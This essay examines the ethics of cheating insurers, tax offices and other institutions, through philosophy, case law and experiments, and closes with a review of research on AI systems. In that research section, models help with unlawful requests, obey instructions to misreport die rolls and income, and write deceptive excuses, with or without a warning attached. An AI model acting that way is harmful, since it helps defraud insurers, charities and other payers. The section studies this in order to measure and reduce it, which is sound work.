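Arthur Ripstein gave a well-known example of a harmless wrong in 2006. A stranger lets themselves into your home while you are out and naps in your bed. You lose nothing and never find out, yet the stranger has wronged you by using what is yours without permission. Budolfson similarly argues that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if one more attacker makes no difference to the outcome. Budolfson's doubts about expected consequences therefore don't extend to acts that violate rights, and a rights theorist would say that fraud is one of them.

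Defenders of a harm-based account can answer that the nap seems wrong because such intrusions are usually dangerous or frightening, and we still react to that even when the example rules out any danger. They can also question whether it would matter so much who controls $400 if people didn't need money and suffer without it. And if the only wrong is bypassing the payer's decision, lying to get $4 seems as bad as lying to get $4 million.

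Rights theorists can reasonably reply that taking more without consent is a greater violation, so a $4 million fraud is worse than a $4 one. But by that measure, taking $400 from an insurer is as great a violation as taking $400 from a neighbour, rich or poor. Anyone who thinks it is worse to take a poor neighbour's rent money has to count harm as well.

The most plausible position uses both accounts. The payer's right explains why the lie is wrong even when nobody feels the loss, and the harm helps determine how serious the wrong is. On this view, a padded claim paid by rich shareholders is still wrong, but less serious than the same lie to a struggling neighbour.

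### Whether a company can be wronged

The rights-based account needs someone who holds the right. A neighbour obviously can, but philosophers disagree about whether a company can.

Peter French argued in 1979 that companies can be full moral persons, with rights as well as duties. A company has rules for turning the choices of many people into a decision, and it can pursue that decision even after all those people have left. It also owns property and makes agreements. If the insurer agreed to pay for genuine losses, it seems natural to say the insurer itself was deceived.

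The usual objection is that a company's ability to make decisions isn't enough to make it a victim. A company can't suffer, so it is hard to see what could be good or bad for it apart from what is good or bad for people. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit accept that companies are real agents but argue that the rights they should have depend on the interests of individuals. On this view, the lie wrongs the owners whose money the company holds, or the policyholders who paid into a common fund on the understanding that it would cover real losses.

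French's side can reply that this makes the victims strangely hard to identify. Shareholders change daily, and none of them owns any particular $400 in the insurer's account. A charitable foundation has no shareholders, yet lying to get a grant from it still seems to wrong someone. Their opponents can answer that the victims in that case are the people the foundation exists to help. They can also say that shareholders have a claim that nobody cheat the company holding their savings, even if they own no particular dollars in its account.

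Neither view permits the owner of the ruined equipment to lie. If the family that fitted the pipe registered its shop as a company, the same people would do the same work, and a false claim for $400 would cost them as much as before. If lying to a company wronged nobody, the family would lose its protection against fraud just by registering.

The dispute can still affect how serious the wrong is. If a company has rights of its own, cheating it may be as serious as cheating a person, whoever its owners are. If its rights only protect people's interests, they may be weaker when those people have little at stake, as when a few very rich owners bear the whole loss. That argument would do little to excuse a padded claim against a mutual insurer, which is owned by ordinary policyholders.

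## Whether an institution's own misconduct excuses cheating it

The insurer in the $400 case has so far done nothing wrong. Suppose instead that it routinely refuses valid claims, keeping money that belongs to its customers, because it knows most of them will give up. Or an online marketplace might freeze a small seller's earnings and ignore all the seller's messages about it, or a state might tax an unpopular minority at twice the normal rate. Someone who lies to get money from such an institution can say that it cheated first and that they are only taking something back.

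John Locke argued similarly in 1689 that where there is no government, anyone may punish a wrongdoer, and the injured person may also take compensation. But he added that people are biased judges of their own cases, and he thought this a good reason to have a government with courts.

"They cheated first" can mean that the liar is recovering a debt, punishing the institution or moving money from rich to poor. Each argument depends on different facts:

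| What has to be true | Recovering a debt | Punishing | Redistributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | The institution owes this person money | It did something seriously wrong | The recipient needs the money much more than the payers do |
| Target | The same institution owes the debt | The people responsible bear the loss | The people who pay are well off |
| Amount | No more than the debt | In proportion to the wrong | No more than the need |
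| Lawful remedy | Complaints and courts have failed or are out of reach | No regulator or court will act | No benefit, loan or charity will meet the need |
| Bystanders | Nobody else loses money that is rightly theirs | Customers and staff don't pay | People who are just as poor don't pay |

People can easily use a real debt to excuse taking more than they are owed. A policyholder whose insurer once underpaid them by $400 might pad the next claim by $2,000 and consider the whole sum getting even. The debt accounts for only $400 of that, so the other $1,600 needs a separate justification.

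### Recovering a debt

Suppose the insurer wrongly underpaid the owner by $400 last year. When water ruins the equipment this year, the owner claims $4,400 instead of $4,000 to recover the $400. The debt is real, the right company pays it and the amount is correct. Other policyholders don't lose anything they had a right to keep, because the insurer should have paid the $400 last year.

Catholic theologians used the term "occult compensation" for secretly taking what a debtor refuses to pay. They allowed it only if the debt was certain, the creditor had no other way to collect it and nobody else suffered. In 1656 Blaise Pascal mocked the doctrine with the story of Jean d'Alba, a servant at a Jesuit college in Paris who took some pewter plates and defended himself in court by citing a Jesuit writer's teaching on low wages. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that servants may secretly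 take from their employers to make up for wages they judge too low.

An employer does not owe a servant more than the wage the servant agreed to, even if that wage seems too low. Nor does an insurer owe a policyholder for ten years of premiums paid without a claim, since the policyholder was covered throughout. People can feel that a business owes them something because they have spent a lot there. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business describes a winery whose customers stole ice buckets, cutting boards and a lawn game. One thief reportedly told the owner that it was fair to take other things after spending so much on wine.

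Even when the debt is real, secretly adding it to a later claim is a poor way to collect it. If the insurer discovers its mistake and pays the missing $400, the owner has received it twice. The owner also risks losing the genuine $4,000, which is far more than the debt. If *p* is the chance that the insurer finds out, the lie breaks even when:

- $400 × (1 − *p*) = $4,000 × *p*, so *p* = 1/11

The owner therefore loses money on average if the insurer catches more than about 9 percent of such lies, even ignoring the risk of prosecution.

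The owner can ask for the same sum honestly by claiming $4,000 for the equipment and writing that the insurer also owes $400 from last year. The insurer may refuse, but it then has to defend the refusal.

### Punishing the institution

Padding a claim is a strange way to punish an insurer, because the padding succeeds only if the insurer doesn't notice it. The managers who decided to refuse valid claims learn nothing from it and probably lose nothing. Policyholders bear part of the $400, including some whose own claims the insurer wrongly refused.

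An angry policyholder who lies to punish an insurer also keeps the money. That gives them an obvious reason to find the insurer guilty, just as a judge who pocketed the fines would have a reason to convict. The policyholder can test their motives by asking whether they would still tell the lie if the $400 had to go to charity.

Regulators may often be weak, and companies might behave better if they feared their customers, but a company can respond to customers' anger only if it can recognise it. Complaints, bad reviews and cancelled policies show that customers object to how the insurer handles claims. A padded claim looks like ordinary greed, and an insurer that detects more padding is likely to check everyone's claims more strictly.

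### Moving money from rich to poor

Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that taking what you urgently need to survive is not really stealing. Many people still sympathise with theft for the poor. Dib-Slamani, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2022), in *Robbing a robber is not robbing*, mention a Spanish mayor who became a cult hero during the austerity of 2012 after organising thefts of food from supermarkets and giving it away.

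Claim padding rarely resembles either case, because the claimant usually keeps the money and must have something insured in the first place. People with more property can also take more. A claimant who adds 10 percent gains $4,000 on a $40,000 loss but only $40 on a $400 loss, and poorer policyholders help pay for both.

The argument is stronger when someone in real hardship cheats a company with rich owners. But it then depends on the person's need and on who bears the loss, so the company's misconduct adds nothing. A hungry person would have the same case for taking bread from an honest supermarket.

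### Whether people act on the excuse

People cheat companies more when they think badly of them. Rotman, Khamitov and Connors (2018), in *Lie, Cheat, and Steal*, told 199 students that Bell Canada, a telecoms company, or Tim Hortons, a coffee chain, was sponsoring their study. A third group heard of no sponsor. The students had three minutes to solve up to 20 number puzzles of the kind Mazar and colleagues used, then reported their own scores, which nobody checked. Two randomly chosen students would receive $2 for each puzzle they said they had solved.

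The average reported score was 8.59 with Bell as the sponsor, 6.54 with Tim Hortons and 6.43 with no sponsor. In a separate test, people had rated Bell as more harmful than Tim Hortons but no larger or richer, so size alone can't explain the difference in scores. Reported scores were about the same with Tim Hortons, a big company with a decent reputation, as with no sponsor. This fits the earlier evidence that large size alone does little to increase cheating.

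The study can't show how much students lied, because every group could cheat. The stakes were also tiny. With two winners among 199 students, each falsely reported puzzle raised a student's expected earnings by about two cents.

In another of the team's experiments, 151 people read about Tritan, an invented drug company. Some read that it had raised its prices by 300 percent, knowing that some patients could no longer afford the drugs. Others read that it had decided against the increase, and a third group read nothing about prices. Compared with that third group, people who read about the price rise had a much stronger wish to see Tritan punished, averaging 4.43 rather than 1.94. Their willingness to lie, cheat or steal to punish it was only slightly higher, at 2.11 rather than 1.56, and well below the middle of the scale. Most people who condemned the company apparently didn't think its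 conduct gave them permission to cheat it.

Neither experiment involved recovering a debt. Tritan was fictional, and the results hardly changed when the researchers left out people who had one of the diseases it treated or were close to someone who did. The Bell result also held after the researchers accounted for whether students had been customers. People seem to cheat such companies because they think the companies deserve it. The test in the table is more demanding for punishment than for collecting a debt.

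An institution's bad reputation can also make people feel less bad about lying to it. Rotman and colleagues asked students to sign a letter to their own internet provider demanding 10 percent off their bill. The researchers openly told some of them to lie by complaining of slow service that they had probably not noticed. Students who lied felt less moral than those who made an honest complaint if they had read that providers generally delivered the advertised speeds. There was no reliable difference among students who had read that many providers deliberately slowed their service. However, students could partly blame the researchers for the lie.

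### Leniency towards robbing a robber

The Algerian experiment by Dib-Slamani and colleagues tested a proverb with French, Spanish and Hebrew versions: robbing a robber is no crime, or at least a forgivable one. In May 2020 they asked 500 people about a thief who takes jewels from the house of a Mr Mahjoubi without violence. The jewels were worth a million dinars, more than four years' pay at the minimum wage. Five groups of 100 each read a different description of Mahjoubi, then rated how immoral the theft was and chose a prison sentence of up to ten years.

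| Description of the victim | Immorality of the theft (1 to 7) | Prison sentence (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest citizen | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Robber | 6.53 | 5.59 |
| Banking executive | 6.58 | 6.48 |
| Customs official | 6.38 | 6.50 |
| No description | 6.36 | 6.76 |

People judged robbing a robber less harshly than robbing an honest citizen and chose a sentence more than a year shorter, but they still rated it near the top of the immorality scale. On this evidence, the proverb is a great exaggeration, because people considered the theft only slightly less wrong when the victim was guilty.

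People judged the theft no more immoral when the story didn't mention Mahjoubi's character than when it called him a robber. So the word "honest" may have increased their disapproval more than the word "robber" reduced it. The victim's guilt had a clearer effect on the thief's sentence, because people gave him less time for robbing a robber than for robbing a man they knew nothing about.

The team expected people to be lenient about robbing bankers too, but found no reliable sign of it. The participants thought bankers slightly more moral than the average Algerian. They thought customs officials much less moral, and judged robbing one less immoral than robbing an honest citizen, though they didn't choose a reliably shorter sentence for the robber. All the victims were individuals, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how people would judge cheating a bank or a customs service.

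### Whether people check the facts

The participants relied on reputation, since nobody told the students what Bell had done wrong or the Algerians that this particular customs official was corrupt. In the internet study, some students read a report that many providers slowed their service, but it named none of them. These students still rated their own provider as more harmful than other students did (3.81 against 3.13).

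That isn't entirely unreasonable, because if many providers cheat, each customer has more reason to suspect their own. But suspicion justifies checking the connection speed, which takes a minute, rather than writing a letter that invents a fault. The stereotype that big firms are unethical is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't identify anything the firm has done.

Customers can hold something against a company that hasn't harmed anyone. *Lying and Cheating the Company*, a study in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, found that people were more likely to cheat a company when it took a political stand they disagreed with, and less likely when they agreed. So two customers with opposite views on gun control could each feel entitled to cheat a different insurer, even if both insurers had paid every claim in full.

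### A genuine claim with a false receipt

The hardest case for a strict view is a lie that gets someone only what the institution already owes them. Suppose the flood also destroyed the owner's receipts. The insurer refuses the $4,000 claim for lack of proof, although the policy doesn't require receipts. The owner then forges receipts showing the exact prices paid, and the insurer pays the claim.

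Nobody has lost money they had a right to keep. The remaining objections are that the owner deceived the insurer's staff and may have had a lawful way to get the money. Bank statements, old photographs or the supplier's records might have proved the purchase. If none of these existed and the owner needed the equipment to earn a living, the lie would be much easier to excuse than padding a claim.

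The owners of the flooded ship were in a similar position when they lied about the alarm. In the UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV & Anor v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016), Lord Sumption wrote that in such a case "the lie is dishonest, but the claim is not". He reasoned that an insurer owes the money from the moment of the loss, whether or not it has accepted the claim, so a lie that doesn't affect the debt gets the policyholder nothing beyond what the insurer already owed.

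Lord Hughes added that such a liar faces other penalties. Courts may disbelieve them even when they tell the truth, and may order them to pay legal costs. Insurers may cancel the policy or charge more in future. Losing a valid claim worth €3.2 million as well would be disproportionate.

Lord Mance disagreed. Most claims never reach trial, so an insurer has to decide with the information it has at the time, and the policyholder tells the lie to influence that decision. Mance accepted that insurers sometimes pay too slowly but said this was no excuse for fraud.

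Mance's point matters more for the morality of the lie than for its legal penalty. When the ship's manager lied, the manager didn't know that the claim was valid, which the court found only years later. The manager had been advised that the insurers might have a defence if the owners were responsible for the ship's condition, and lied partly to draw attention away from that possibility. Someone who lies to get "only what I'm owed" is usually relying on their own opinion of a disputed debt. In the stamp collector's case in 1927, Lord Sumner warned that such a claimant "decides his own case in his own mind in his own favour".

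The majority didn't approve of the lie either. Sumption said that the lie was no more moral for having turned out to be unnecessary. The decision limits a penalty but doesn't allow claimants to forge receipts.

It also doesn't protect an owner who forges receipts for $4,400 from losing the whole claim. Padding a claim to offset an expected reduction carries the same risk. If the insurer cuts every claim by 10 percent, an owner might claim $4,444 to receive $4,000. A court would probably treat the claim as exaggerated if the owner lied about the prices. And if the insurer paid in full, the owner would have taken $444 too much.

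### Stricter rules in American policies

An American homeowner who forged the same receipts for $4,000 could lose all cover. PropertyCasualty360's *Review of Policy Provisions and Court Decisions* (2014) quotes a standard homeowners' clause that removes cover if a policyholder has "intentionally concealed or misrepresented any material fact", before or after a loss. The 1991 version let the insurer cancel the entire policy. According to FEMA's *Section VII. General Conditions*, such a lie voids a federal flood insurance policy, and the policyholder can't replace it with another from the same programme.

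Much depends on the word "material", which means important enough to matter. The English majority asked whether the lie affected what the insurer owed under the facts the court later established. American courts have generally asked whether a reasonable insurer would have considered the false statement important while investigating the claim. A fake receipt offered as proof of ownership clearly passes the American test.

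In *Longobardi v. Chubb Ins. Co. of New Jersey* (1990), a burglary victim had misled insurers after the loss. The Supreme Court of New Jersey let the insurers refuse to pay without proving that the lie had harmed them, as Casemine's *Material Post-Loss Misrepresentations Void Insurance Policies* explains. An owner in New Jersey could therefore lose a valid $4,000 claim over a lie that wouldn't defeat the claim in England.

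Insurers still have to prove that a policyholder lied. In a dispute with State Farm over a house fire, a trial judge ruled that the policyholder's "excuse for lying is not relevant". According to a New Jersey Courts opinion, the appeal judges reversed the decision because State Farm had not shown that the policyholder deliberately misrepresented important facts.

The timing of a lie can matter too, especially if the insurer has already refused to pay. In England, the rule that fraud defeats a claim stops applying once a lawsuit begins, because courts have their own ways of dealing with liars. Most American courts also refuse to cancel cover for lies told during a lawsuit. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1994) rejected any fixed rule and left juries to decide whether a lie still mattered when the policyholder told it.

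The contrast between the countries has exceptions. Texas has changed the American rule by statute, and English insurers might try to restore the stricter rule by writing it into their policies, as Sinclair, Savage and Folkard (2016) pointed out in *Versloot Dredging and the sudden death of fraudulent devices*. The law firm CMS warns in *Insurance*, its note on the case, that policyholders could challenge such terms as unreasonable.

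Australian judges have disagreed about whether a lie told to support a valid insurance claim forfeits it. In a 1982 case, burglars had forced a door, and the victim damaged it further before photographing it for the insurer. The victim still won. In 2001 a car owner lost a valid claim after pretending that thieves had been driving when her son crashed the car. She wrongly believed that the policy didn't cover him. The UK Supreme Court discussed both cases before choosing the more lenient approach.

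### Secret evasion and open refusal

Taxpayers with a grievance can refuse to pay without lying. In 1846 Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail for refusing to pay a tax to a government that supported slavery. The owner of the ruined equipment could likewise file an accurate tax return, withhold $88 and explain why. Overstating the loss by $400 saves the same $88, but the tax office never learns that anyone objected.

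Openly refusing to pay a tax is still illegal, and it may be wrong if the tax is fair. But it gives officials a chance to answer and shows other people that the refuser is willing to be punished. Secret evasion isn't evidence of sincerity, because a person who hates the government's policies and a person who wants money for a holiday can file identical false returns.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. After the pogrom of November 1938, the German government imposed a levy of a billion Reichsmarks on the country's Jews. Those who hid valuables from the tax office did nothing wrong, since the state was robbing them, its courts offered no protection and open refusal would have been dangerous. This case meets every condition for taking back one's own property. The same justification does not extend to a taxpayer who merely thinks the rates are too high and lives in a country with elections and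 tax courts.

### What a wronged customer can do

A policyholder whose insurer behaves badly can push back hard without lying. They can claim for every item the policy covers, at the full replacement price if the policy allows it, and demand written reasons for any refusal. In Britain, consumers and small businesses can then complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order an insurer to pay. For policies taken out since May 2017, policyholders can also claim damages if an insurer takes unreasonably long to pay.

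American policyholders can complain to their state's insurance department or, in many states, sue an insurer for refusing a claim in bad faith. Debevoise lists the risk of such lawsuits among the reasons insurers hesitate to reject a partly genuine claim outright. Taxpayers can appeal an assessment, and sellers whose earnings have been frozen by a marketplace may be able to go to arbitration or small claims court.

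These remedies can be slow, and many people give up because the paperwork is tedious. An AI agent could help a great deal by finding the relevant policy terms, organising the evidence and meeting the deadlines. The agent can't verify a grievance from one side's account, but it doesn't need to in order to help with an honest complaint, because the ombudsman or court will hear from the insurer before deciding.

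## How AI systems respond to requests to cheat institutions

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they may have absorbed the human tendency to mind cheating less when a big organisation loses the money. But a model might instead refuse to help cheat an insurer and agree to help cheat a neighbour, because insurance fraud and tax evasion are well-known crimes, whereas adding $400 to a neighbour's bill can look like an ordinary private dispute.

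Researchers have studied how often models help with crimes, how often they obey instructions to cheat, and how they judge other people's wrongdoing. None of the studies below tests the same request with different victims, but they give some idea of what such a test might find.

### Requests based on court cases

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, tested ten models with EVIL, a set of 5,747 unlawful requests based on Chinese and American criminal cases. A language model wrote each request for them by turning the facts of a case into a first-person story, usually about a crime still being planned, and adding a question. In one American example, someone planning to shoplift a designer handbag asks how to get it to the car without looking suspicious. The requests cover 269 offences and 50 unlawful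 aims, from choosing a time and place to inventing an excuse afterwards.

An answer counted as safe only if it gave no help with the unlawful aim. The team separately recorded whether each answer was "responsible", meaning it both warned of the consequences and suggested a lawful alternative. GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own. On a sample, its safety marks matched those of human experts about 97 percent of the time for the Chinese cases and 99 percent for the American ones.

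| Model | Safe, China | Safe, US | Responsible, China | Responsible, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 57.2% | 43.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 82.7% | 84.9% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2% | 66.7% | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 53.2% | 68.1% | 55.9% |
| o3-mini | 60.4% | 71.4% | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-3.1 | 33.1% | 46.1% | 58.1% | 53.2% |

GPT-4o helped with roughly 43 percent of the requests in both countries. Llama-3.1 had the best safety rates of the ten models, but its safe answers were mostly bare refusals.

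A model may warn the user and still help with an unlawful request. Mistral-3.1 gave safe answers to 33 percent of the Chinese requests but responsible ones to 58 percent, so at least 25 percent of its answers contained both a proper warning and unlawful help. The owner of the ruined equipment could likewise get a paragraph about the risk of losing the whole claim, followed by a claim letter for $4,400.

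Newer models have replaced all ten, so these rates don't describe the assistants people use now. The differences between types of crime may still hold, but only new tests can show whether they do.

### Which crimes drew more help

Wang and colleagues sorted the crimes by whether they harmed people, property or society, and compared the results for two models in each country. The models helped most often with crimes against society. The table shows how many percentage points lower their safety rates were for these crimes. Each figure is the midpoint of the 95 percent confidence interval in brackets after it.

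| Country and model | Compared with crimes against persons | Compared with property crimes |
|---|---|---|
| China, GPT-4o | 9 (2.6 to 14.5) | 7 (1.9 to 12.8) |
| China, DeepSeek-R1 | 12 (6.2 to 18.0) | 9 (3.1 to 14.0) |
| US, GPT-4o | 5 (0.6 to 9.8) | 6 (2.7 to 9.7) |
| US, o3-mini | 7 (2.6 to 10.7) | 6 (2.6 to 8.8) |

GPT-4o's 5-point gap in the American cases is the least certain of these, because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.067).

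The models helped with property crimes about as much as with crimes against persons. The two columns differ by at most about four points, and GPT-4o helped slightly less with property crimes in the American cases. Some requests seem to count in more than one category, since the American comparison between crimes against society and property crimes covers 3,384 requests, but the benchmark has only 2,905 for that country. Such an overlap would make the gaps look smaller than they are.

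Both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also gave safe answers less often when the Chinese judgments stated a shorter prison term. A $400 overstatement would come near the bottom of almost any sentencing scale, so a model with this pattern might treat it lightly whether the victim was an insurer or a neighbour.

The team suspects that models have weaker safeguards against ordinary crimes because they learn from news and encyclopaedias that dwell on violent and sensational ones. That cause would differ from the human one. People seem to spare a small shop partly because it looks easy to hurt, whereas a model may have had less training in refusing petty crime.

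Models also helped more with deceptive excuses than with carrying out the crime. For o3-mini in the American cases, the gap was 14 to 21 points. An owner whose insurer has questioned the extra $400 might therefore get more help with passing it off as a mistake than with adding it in the first place.

### Why the benchmark doesn't measure the victim's size

The extra help with crimes against society doesn't show that models are lenient towards institutions. The team's examples of such crimes are drug offences, illegal gambling, drunk driving and money laundering, which don't usually involve lying to an organisation to get its money. The closest offence to cheating a tax office is smuggling, which often avoids import duty. Models gave safe answers to fewer than 60 percent of the smuggling requests in both countries, but the same was true of gambling and disorderly conduct, so the government's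 lost revenue probably isn't the reason.

Fraud counts as a property crime, along with shoplifting, robbery and extortion. The victims in this category include both shops and people threatened in the street, so an average across the category could hide a large difference between companies and individuals.

Comparing shoplifting with robbery wouldn't isolate the effect of the victim either, because robbery is violent and tends to carry a longer sentence. Violence alone seems to make models more cautious. In the American cases, GPT-4o's safety rate was 3.5 to 12.1 points higher for violent crimes than for non-violent ones.

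### Agents that obey instructions to cheat

EVIL tested models' written answers to questions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that report figures on someone's behalf, which is closer to filing a claim.

In one task, people reported ten die rolls and earned a cent per dot. People who reported honestly earned about 35 cents on average, while anyone who reported ten sixes earned 60, and the researchers paid the difference. In the other task, people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. A 35 percent tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross, so anyone who declared too little took money from a charity, not a government.

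Participants wrote instructions for an agent, either another person or a language model. Some of these instructions asked for full cheating, such as declaring no income. Human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98 percent, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent.

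People might have worded their requests differently for machines, so the team also gave the models the instructions written for human agents, and vice versa. The models still obeyed, and many of the human agents still refused.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that models cheated less in the tax task because tax evasion invokes well-known moral rules. If so, models might also be more careful about insurance fraud than about a neighbour's bill. But the tasks differed in other ways too. The tax task had a sympathetic victim, and it was about keeping money already earned instead of gaining more.

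The die-roll result can show little about whether models are more willing to cheat some victims than others. A model that obeys 98 percent of instructions to cheat could hardly comply more often if the victim were different. A difference between victims can only appear in requests that the model sometimes refuses.

People can also get an agent to cheat without asking it to lie. In another experiment with 597 participants, about 95 percent were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. The share was about 75 percent when they had to write exact rules for a machine, and only about 15 percent when they could set a dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". An owner who tells an agent to "get as much as you can" from the insurer is doing much the same as turning the dial towards profit.

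### What a prohibition changes

Köbis and colleagues then added a line to discourage the models from cheating. They tried a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting in this task was dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each one either in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message.

The ban is a task-specific guardrail, because it forbids a named kind of cheating in the task at hand. It worked best at the end of the user's message, where it multiplied the odds that a model would obey by about 0.008 in the die-roll task and 0.06 in the tax task. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Starting from the average rates without a guardrail, that gives:

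- die roll: 95/5 × 0.008 = 0.15, or about 13 percent obedience
- tax: 60/40 × 0.06 = 0.09, or about 8 percent obedience

These conversions are rough because the models reacted differently. GPT-4, the oldest, mostly stopped cheating in the die-roll task whichever line the team added and wherever they put it. The added lines had less effect on the newer models. In the tax task, a statement in the system prompt that misreporting was dishonest had no reliable effect.

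A company that runs an agent for insurance claims could automatically add a ban on cheating to every message. But it would need to anticipate each kind of cheating, and a claimant could avoid the ban by using a general-purpose assistant.

General safety training didn't solve the problem in EVIL either. Wang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1, on widely used safety datasets. Training them to imitate example answers made them less safe in several cases. Training them to prefer better answers to worse ones worked somewhat better, but didn't consistently make them safer. The results may differ for larger models and for AI companies' private datasets.

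### How models judge other people's wrongdoing

A model's opinion of cheating may differ from what it does when a user asks for help. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports how six models answered 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes were assault, burglary and fraud, each at four levels of severity, and the fraud cases ranged from padding expenses by $20 to $20,000. The culprit could be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each model said whether reporting the crime was right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would report it.

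All six systems favoured reporting more often when the crime was more serious and less often when the culprit was closer to the witness. They answered that reporting was right typically more than 90 percent of the time, but predicted that people would report much less often. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their answers about what was right than to their predictions about people.

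A model can therefore predict that people will be lenient without being lenient in its own answers. It might predict that many people would see little wrong with a padded claim against a national insurer and still advise the policyholder against it.

The experiment varied who committed the crime but not who suffered from it. The main results combine all three crimes, so they don't separate padded expenses, which usually cost an employer money, from burglary, which usually harms a household. Even a separate comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of the victim, because the two acts are very different.

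Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked whether models judge rule-breaking differently depending on how well institutions work where the prompt's language is spoken. Six models rated the acceptability of short stories in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one story, a self-employed tradesperson under-reports income in a country where officials routinely misappropriate taxes. Other stories were about private life, such as one in which a sibling secretly takes a double share of an inheritance.

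On average, the models rated the stories about institutions as more acceptable than the private ones. In the Mandarin version of the first study, for example, four Western models gave the institutional stories an average rating of 2.84 and the private ones 1.79. But the institutional stories also included peaceful protesters and employees who exposed safety violations. Few people would equate these acts with cheating on a tax return, so the higher ratings don't necessarily show leniency towards cheating institutions.

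A more informative comparison uses two versions of the same institutional stories, one stating outright that the institution was failing and the other leaving this unclear. Average acceptability did not differ systematically between them. Saying that an institution was failing apparently did little to make models excuse breaking its rules, although this result also combines tax evasion with protest and bribery.

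The evidence that language matters is weak. Ratings varied more between languages when the stories left the institution's failure unclear than they did in the private stories. But across all nine languages, the differences did not reliably follow the quality of institutions (correlation 0.16, p = 0.21). Excluding Chinese raised the correlation to 0.52, but Powdthavee chose to do this only after seeing the results, and treats the finding as a hypothesis to test.

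Both studies recorded opinions about imaginary people. A model that gives tax evasion two out of five might still fill in the false return.

### A test that changes only the victim

To find out whether models share the human leniency, researchers could give a model the same request several times and change only who pays. Suppose a user supplies receipts for $4,000 and asks for a letter that puts the loss at $4,400. The letter could go to any of the four victims in the running case:

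| Victim | Overstatement | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | $400 | $400 |
| Family-run shop | $400 | $400 |
| National insurer | $400 | $400 |
| Tax office, same lie | $400 | $88 |
| Tax office, same loss | About $1,800 | About $400 |

The tax office needs two versions because, if a model helped more with the $400 overstatement, the reason might be the smaller loss.

Wang and colleagues have already used this method to study users. They added a phrase such as "As a woman" to each request and left the rest unchanged. In the American cases, GPT-4o's safety rate was 2.7 to 6.5 points lower for users described as members of a racial minority than for users described as White. A test of victims would change only the description of the victim.

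Scorers should record help, warning and refusal separately, since an answer can include more than one. They should also distinguish help with the false $400 from help with the genuine $4,000. A model that writes an honest claim for the $4,000 and declines to add the $400 has done something useful, which a count of refusals would not show.

There should also be an honest version of the request for each victim, in which the receipts do add up to $4,400. If a model hesitates over the honest version too, it may be reacting to the word "insurer" rather than to the lie. The wording should avoid "fraud" and "evasion", which would label the act as a crime for some victims but not for others. A family-run shop is both small and personal, so including a small shop with no mention of family would help separate the effects of size and personal connection.

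Matching the requests makes the results more precise. Suppose researchers write 500 versions of the request and send each one twice, once with the insurer as the victim and once with the neighbour. The model helps against only the insurer in 60 cases and against only the neighbour in 20. In the other 420, it treats them alike. Then:

- gap = (60 − 20) ÷ 500 = 8 percentage points
- 95 percent confidence interval = 4.6 to 11.4 points

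If the researchers had used different wordings for the two victims, with overall help rates of 40 and 32 percent, the gap would still be 8 points, but the interval would run from 2.1 to 13.9 points.

A gap like this would show that the model is more likely to cheat the insurer, but not why. Adding cases with a rich neighbour and an insurer owned by its policyholders would show whether the model responds to the kind of victim or to the wealth of the people who pay. Researchers could also read the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "the company can afford it". Wang and colleagues similarly analysed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for stereotypes about users, though they caution that such text is an incomplete account of how a model reaches its answer.

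The test should cover agents that can submit the form as well as chatbots that only draft it, because a model may behave differently when it acts. Researchers would also have to repeat the test for each new model.

### AI-assisted claims and refunds in practice

Verisk's *Fraud in the age of gen AI* describes an informal trial in which the writers asked ChatGPT what defences insurers use against fraud and got a detailed answer. When they asked how to get past those defences, it refused and offered to help with legitimate insurance questions. It was sensible to answer only the first question, because an honest customer might well want to know how insurers check claims. But a single conversation can't show how reliably ChatGPT makes this distinction, and the trial didn't include a request to cheat anyone other than insurers.

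There is more evidence that people use AI to support false claims than there is of how often they do it. Many organisations now pay claims based on photographs. Debevoise points out that insurers accept photographs of damage and employers accept photographs of receipts, and that image models can fake both. Insurance Post's *Experts weigh up AI threats and opportunities within fraud* reports that in September 2025 Mike Haley, chief executive of the British fraud-prevention body Cifas, described a startling rise in the use of AI to create and alter documents for fraudulent claims.

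In 2026, executives at an insurance technology conference in Las Vegas gave a similar warning that AI-made claims were outpacing the industry's defences (Insurance Business, *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up*, 2026). A report covered in Cawley's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* (2026) also attributes a rise in fake claims to AI. These are warnings from an industry that loses money to fraud, not counts of AI-made claims.

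In 2025, Aviva detected suspect claims worth £233 million, an average of about £12,700 each. These figures include claims that didn't involve AI. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused*, links the record to the growing use of AI-generated images and documents. The total isn't enough to determine how much of the increase AI caused, because Aviva may also have become better at catching fraud. And with an average this high, the figures reveal little about people who add a few hundred pounds to a genuine loss.

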